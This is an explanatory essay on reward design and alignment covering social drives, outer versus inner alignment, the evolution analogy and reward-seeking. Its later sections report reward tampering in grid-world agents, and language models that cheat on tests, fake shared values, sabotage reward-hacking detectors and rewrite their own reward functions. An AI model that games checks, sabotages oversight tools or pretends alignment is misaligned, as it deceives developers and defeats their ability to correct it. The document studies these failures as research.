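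The most useful idea for designers is that a reward can depend on an agent's thoughts. Almost all AI rewards depend only on visible behaviour and its results, so a penalty for lying applies only to lies that are detected. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. If you realize an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, you feel good at that moment, although nothing around you has changed. Imagining how a friend would react to what you are doing can have a similar, weaker effect, which Byrnes thinks is the basis of pride. An agent with such a reward might find dishonesty unpleasant even when nobody detects it.

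Byrnes compares this reward to curiosity to explain why evolution selected for it rather than for ruthless calculation. People and animals often do useful things, such as exploring or cooperating, because they find them rewarding in themselves, whereas a perfect reasoner would do them only as a means to something else. Singh and colleagues explain play in the same way.

The most immediate objection is that nobody knows how these circuits work. Byrnes agrees, and calls the current account a hypothesis that needs experimental data, including maps of the connections between neurons. The account also leaves gaps in explaining behaviour. A commenter on *Social drives 2* points out that a desire for approval could explain why people keep enforcing a norm that others already enforce, but can't easily explain how they began punishing harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes.

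The same circuits also seem to produce cruelty. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a single "compassion / spite circuit" with four kinds of reward, including sympathy, approval and schadenfreude, or pleasure in another's misfortune. The circuit would also underlie much of people's status-seeking. In a discussion of the reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes suggests that programmers could strengthen some drives and weaken others, much as people naturally differ in how much they care about status. This is possible if the drives can be adjusted separately. But if one circuit produces both sympathy for friends and pleasure in the suffering of enemies, designers may not be able to keep the first without the second. They would also have to control whom the agent regarded as an enemy.

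Finally, human social rewards work in people, who grow up slowly among others, are roughly equal in strength, and can't copy themselves. In the same discussion, a commenter says that we can trust each new generation with the future only because later generations have been able to repair its mistakes, whereas a powerful AI might do something irreversible. Byrnes accepts the risk and defends the approach as possibly the "least bad option".

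The 2009 theory strengthens this objection because it ties a reward to a particular agent and range of environments. A desire for approval may keep people honest partly because they depend on neighbours who remember what they did. An agent that could run thousands of copies of itself might satisfy the same desire with the copies' approval. Researchers could start to test this in small simulations by rewarding agents for others' welfare or approval, then removing human limits one at a time. If cooperation broke down as soon as one agent became much stronger than the rest, or could copy itself, designers would know that the reward had depended on that limit to work.

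## Does a well-chosen reward give the agent the intended goal?

Even a carefully chosen reward may not give an agent the goal its designer intended. The reward may not match the designer's objective, or the agent may learn to pursue something other than the reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call matching the reward to the objective *outer alignment* and matching the learned goal to the reward *inner alignment*.

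### Human examples of the two gaps

A taste for sugar shows how an unchanged reward function can stop serving the objective behind it when the environment changes. When sweet food was scarce and usually nourishing, people who found it rewarding ate better. Now that the food supply has changed, the same taste leads people to drink more sugar than is good for them, or to drink sweeteners that contain no energy. Biologists call this an *evolutionary mismatch*.

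Contraception separates sex, which is rewarding, from children, which count towards fitness. Using it doesn't always lower fitness, since parents who space out births may raise more healthy children. Deciding never to have children is a clearer case, and Hubinger and colleagues give it as a possible example of people doing badly by evolution's standard.

Selection has had little time to adapt human rewards to these inventions. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates how much faster culture changes than genes. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture changes about 100,000 times faster. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is so large that culture would still change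 much faster even if they were badly wrong.

Designers can also make a reward differ from its objective by rewarding a means to that objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Suppose a hospital wants healthy patients, believes that short waits help, and rewards a scheduling program for short waits. The program could then earn reward by turning patients away. The thirst penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment also rewarded a means, but the search had tested its effect on meals.

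An agent can also learn a goal that differs from its reward. Someone may believe that heroin would feel better than anything else in their life, but refuse it because they care about their children. Their brain would generate a large reward signal if they took the drug, but they have learned to want something else. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner suggests that this is why people usually don't seek to stimulate their own reward circuits.

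People do care how things feel, though. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal, so neither example measures exactly how far human goals differ from reward.

### How training can leave the goal open

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap between reward and learned goal with an imaginary agent in a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. It would therefore get the same reward in every training maze whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to either.

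Which one it picks depends on details of the learner. Suppose the agent scores objects by their redness and their door shape, and each reward raises the weight on a feature in proportion to how strongly the agent senses it. If redness registers with a strength of 2 and door shape with a strength of 1, training might produce weights of 2 and 1. The scores are then:

- red door: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5
- red vase: 2 × 2 = 4
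- blue door: 1 × 1 = 1

The agent passes the blue door and goes to the vase. More training in the old mazes would not help, because pursuing either goal earns the same reward there. The designer has to add a blue door or a red vase to the training mazes, and so has to think of the difference in advance.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained systems that carry out a search of their own. A network is a mesa-optimizer if it compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best on some internal objective. A bottle cap, by contrast, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. If a mesa-optimizer's internal objective were to reach red things, it could find new ways to reach them in places it had never seen, and so remain competent at the wrong task.

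### The evolution argument

Human evolution is the best-known example of a selection process whose products pursue something else. As an argument about AI, it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more surviving descendants.
2. Most people today do not aim to leave as many descendants as possible.
3. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce agents that aim at another.
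4. Training changes an AI system so that it earns more reward.
5. Training can therefore produce a system that aims at something other than reward.

One example is enough to establish the third step, so the argument supports a conclusion about what *can* happen. It doesn't show how often this happens or what goal the system will have instead.

Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison with evolution in this modest form. They describe evolution as having produced human brains, which search for ways to meet objectives of their own. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a case exists, but they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also note that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything, so selection need not produce an agent with goals.

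Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has used the example for much longer. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why evolution made brains that would invent condoms instead of agents that cared only about their genes and had sex only to reproduce. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they argue that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception, so they conclude that we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful enough to kill us.

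To support this, the book also claims that some of an AI's odd preferences would stay hidden until it had reflected on its goals or built new AIs, and that developers would struggle to correct the ones they did find. These claims, more than the example of evolution, are needed to get from "training can go wrong" to "it almost certainly will". People's liking for ice cream isn't evidence about how well developers can find and fix unwanted goals, because nobody was checking our ancestors for such goals.

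Some objections don't refute the modest version of the evolution argument. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, but acknowledges that the argument can instead compare fitness to the score that guides training. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a huge success by evolution's measure because our genes exist in so many copies. That is true so far, and it counts against the idea that different aims must lead to disaster. But the second step of the evolution argument is about what people aim at, and people can leave many descendants without aiming to.

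### Which process resembles training?

A more serious objection is that the argument compares AI training with the wrong process. Evolution acted only indirectly, by shaping the genes that build a brain, including its reward function and its way of learning. Each person then learned during their own life. AI training directly adjusts the network that will act, so Pope compares it to learning within a life.

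This comparison helps explain the taste for ice cream. Pope argues that people in both the ancestral and modern environments learn throughout their lives, so the two are more like separate training runs than like training and deployment, as the usual account treats them. A modern child eats ice cream, receives a reward, and learns to like it. The child never learned in the ancestral environment, so the taste isn't something learned there that went wrong in the modern one.

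Pope argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building a learner whose own reward left out human values, giving it billions of times more learning than the outer process received, and letting it run unsupervised. Pope concludes that the human case is no evidence that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals.

Steven Byrnes, whose work on human social drives looks for rewards that designers could copy, offers a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) He matches the parts as follows:

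| Human being | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that people write for training and running the agent |
| Learning during life | Training |
| Adult thought and behaviour | The trained agent |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers have taken its place. Byrnes says the analogy with evolution would fit only if an automated outer search found an inner algorithm, the search did most of the design work, and the inner algorithm was intelligent without further help from the search. He expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, much as the Wright brothers studied birds without breeding them. He also expects an AGI to keep learning as it works, as a person does when following a conversation.

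Current language models share features with both pictures. People designed their learning algorithm, as Byrnes expected. But like the product of an outer search, a trained model can answer a question without further training, using procedures that nobody wrote. The main difference from evolution is that training adjusts these procedures directly, whereas natural selection could shape a person's thoughts only through genes.

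A reward chosen by engineers can still fail to match their objective, just as evolved rewards can fail to match evolution's. Byrnes imagines a designer who built humans for life on the savannah and gave them sensible rewards, such as pain for injury and pleasure for sweet food. The designer would still be surprised by ice cream, fashion and people who take drugs to suppress their own hunger. To avoid rewarding an AI for the equivalent of eating ice cream, developers would have to recognize every such case, which is the original difficulty of matching the reward to the objective.

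Developers have some advantages over natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares them to dog breeders, who choose both the environment and the traits to favour. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Language models can also represent ideas such as "what my developers want", whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive.

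The essay also gives reasons for caution. A superintelligent dog might prefer to replace us with better owners. Rewarding a model for being enjoyable to talk to may produce one that flatters people or confirms their delusions. And a model that understands its developers' wishes won't necessarily act on them.

### Is reward what the agent wants?

Turner thinks reinforcement learners usually don't end up wanting reward itself, though many people assume they do. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing and thinking before the reward arrived. For example, a person who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to go to the restaurant, order and take a bite. They come to want reward itself only if thoughts about reward helped lead to the meal.

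The mathematics of policy learning fits this description. In the inner update that Zheng and colleagues used, for example, reward only sets how far the policy moves towards the chosen action. The policy doesn't have to represent reward, and it can keep acting without reward after training ends.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. Turner argues that the robot would have little reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to put rubbish in bins. If the robot pressed the button itself, the reward would train it to press the button, and less rubbish would reach the bin. This argument assumes that the robot cares about rubbish before it finds the button. If it presses the button by accident early in training, the reward will strengthen pressing,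 so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach at first.

The evolution argument supports Turner here. Natural selection favored fitness but did not produce people who seek fitness. So it doesn't follow, as some argue, that training that selects for reward must produce an agent that seeks reward. Such training also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the door or the red object.

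If reward and task completion always occur together in training, an agent's behaviour there can't show which one it is pursuing. Experimenters could test this by offering a choice between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably takes the reward.

Turner limits the argument to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning from a model of the world. The simulated birds that foraged for worms did plan. Their program calculated which actions its model predicted would bring the most reward, so reward was literally their target. Language models raise another difficulty. They have read about reward before anyone trains them with it, so they may already have thoughts about earning reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since acknowledged this, and now considers reward-seeking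 models more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default.

### What the search for rewards can and cannot settle

Singh, Lewis and Barto's theory clarifies part of this dispute. It predicts that an animal with too little time and information to learn from fitness directly will be indifferent to fitness, so people's indifference need not mean that their learning went wrong. The taste for sugar comes from the outer search, which selected a reward for one range of environments and could not account for another.

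The theory is less useful for determining what an agent comes to want. Its formula scores a reward function by the histories that result, and two agents can have identical histories while pursuing different goals. If every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks redness have the same history and the same fitness. Even a perfect search over reward functions could not distinguish them unless it included a world where they behaved differently.

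The problem hardly arose in the original experiments. A Q-learning agent has only a table of estimated returns, so apart from errors in the table, it has nothing else to pursue. The problem matters for agents that can form general concepts and use them in new situations.

### A capped reward that agents still exploited

*Satisfied, Not Solving* describes a failure that neither gap fully captures. Chase Metoyer gave agents a reward under which solving the task was the best policy, and they still didn't learn to solve it.

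The reward had a ceiling, which some researchers consider a safety feature. If cheating can never earn more than a small fixed amount, an agent should have no reason to abandon a task worth more. Metoyer tested this in two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A quick solution earned almost 1, and one at the time limit earned as little as 0.1.

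The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open things. Each started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. As in homeostatic theories, the agent's reward was the fall in its drive, here the sum of the squared needs. The drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key reduced one need to zero and gave a reward of about 0.25. Any rise in the drive gave a negative reward of the same size, so the total reward from this source could never exceed 0.75 in an episode.

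Metoyer then changed a seventh action, which normally did nothing, so that it set all three needs to zero. This is reward tampering, because the agent changes the information used to calculate its reward. Taking this action once at the start earned the entire 0.75.

An agent that never solved the puzzle could therefore earn at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out solutions for 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46, after discounting, by both pressing the reset once or twice and solving the puzzle, so the reward gave it no reason to give up on the task.

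These results come from 20 agents in each condition, trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. An agent counted as solving the puzzle if it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time near the end of training.

| Puzzle and growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
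| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

"Rescaling" is an optional step in PPO that adjusts the learning signals in each batch to a common size. The reset was just as damaging without rescaling.

The agents did not learn to spend all their time pressing the reset button. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent, and their choices among the seven actions were close to random. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. A second press right after the first earns almost nothing, because the needs have grown for only one step. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75 available from their needs and little else. An agent that aimed to maximize its reward would also have solved the puzzle.

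With rescaling on, the reset made a helpful reward harmful. In DoorKey, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with only the task reward. Adding the satisfaction reward raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well cut it to 1. In Metoyer's later study, a reward found by search failed in the same way.

### A price on resetting

Metoyer next charged the agents for each press in DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step:

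| Cost per press | Agents that solved the puzzle | Share of steps spent pressing | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0.90 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents learned the task in every case, though more slowly than they did without a reset. Metoyer had predicted success in only about 3 of the 20. In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The penalty that failed was just below this threshold, and Metoyer tested none between it and 0.1.

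The cap failed because it limits only the reward available from an exploit and doesn't control how a learner responds to it. Metoyer's explanation is that agents act at random early in training and press the reset about once every seven steps, so they already collect nearly all the reward their needs can provide. Each press is also rewarded immediately, whereas a random agent rarely reaches the goal. The frequent small rewards may keep the agent from learning from the occasional large one.

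Some of the training records fit this account. Half of the agents with a reset had reached the goal by about step 27,000 of two million, and only one of 80 never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before losing it. Most seem to have found the goal by luck without learning how to return. The records don't test the explanation directly, and Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to act at random, which could matter a great deal.

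Some agents without a reset exploited the reward differently, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This is reward hacking, because the agents used ordinary actions in the puzzle and did not alter the reward process. In DoorKey with rescaling on, no agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. It was a poor strategy even by their own reward, because the other two needs went unmet and the total became negative. In KeyCorridor, no agent was still doing it persistently at the end of training, so this failure depends more on the task than the reset failure does.

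### Cheating that spreads in language models

Language models also exploit their rewards, but they usually earn more reward by doing so. For example, a model asked to write a working program might instead write one that just returns the exact answers the tests expect. The model earns its reward because the program passes the tests, even though the program doesn't work on other inputs.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in this way can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early with a success code, so that the tests appeared to pass.

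The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases, although nothing in training had rewarded sabotage. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

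One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the misconduct no longer spread to other situations. Cheating earned the same reward with or without this permission, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. That seems to have depended on whether cheating counted as a violation. The result is good evidence for a gap between reward and learned goal, but weaker evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks that allowed them.

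In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied whether language models would tamper with the reward itself. They trained the models on a series of exploitable tasks, beginning with flattery and moving on to more sophisticated and serious cheating. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do, but they did so in fewer than one trial in 500. This is some evidence that exploiting rewards can lead to tampering with them, and also that these models had no strong general desire for reward.

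*Satisfied, Not Solving* describes two more recent studies that are closer to its own. David Africa and Hans Ting (2025) found that language models gave themselves inflated grades when those grades determined their reward. Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao (2026) put language-model agents into text versions of small grid worlds designed to test AI safety. Reinforcement learning fixed the agents on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging more random behaviour didn't solve the problem, because slight encouragement had no effect and strong encouragement made training unstable.

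The grid puzzles and the language models both show that knowing the best policy under a reward, or how much reward an agent earns, isn't enough to infer what the agent will learn. The failures otherwise differ. Metoyer's agents earned less than half the reward they could have and learned very little, while the language models in the Anthropic study earned high rewards but also learned unwanted behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao's study is the most similar to Metoyer's, but one of its exploits scored higher than the intended behaviour on the reward in use.

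The remedies don't obviously transfer either. A small penalty for each press worked in a puzzle where the program could detect every press, but developers can't penalize a language model for cheating they don't notice. A grid-world agent, in turn, couldn't interpret a statement that resetting is acceptable.

Metoyer speculates about one way the grid-world failure might occur in language models. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards within the group. If part of the reward came from the model's own assessment of its work, and successes on the real task were rare, the easy reward might again drown out the rare one. Nobody has tested this yet.
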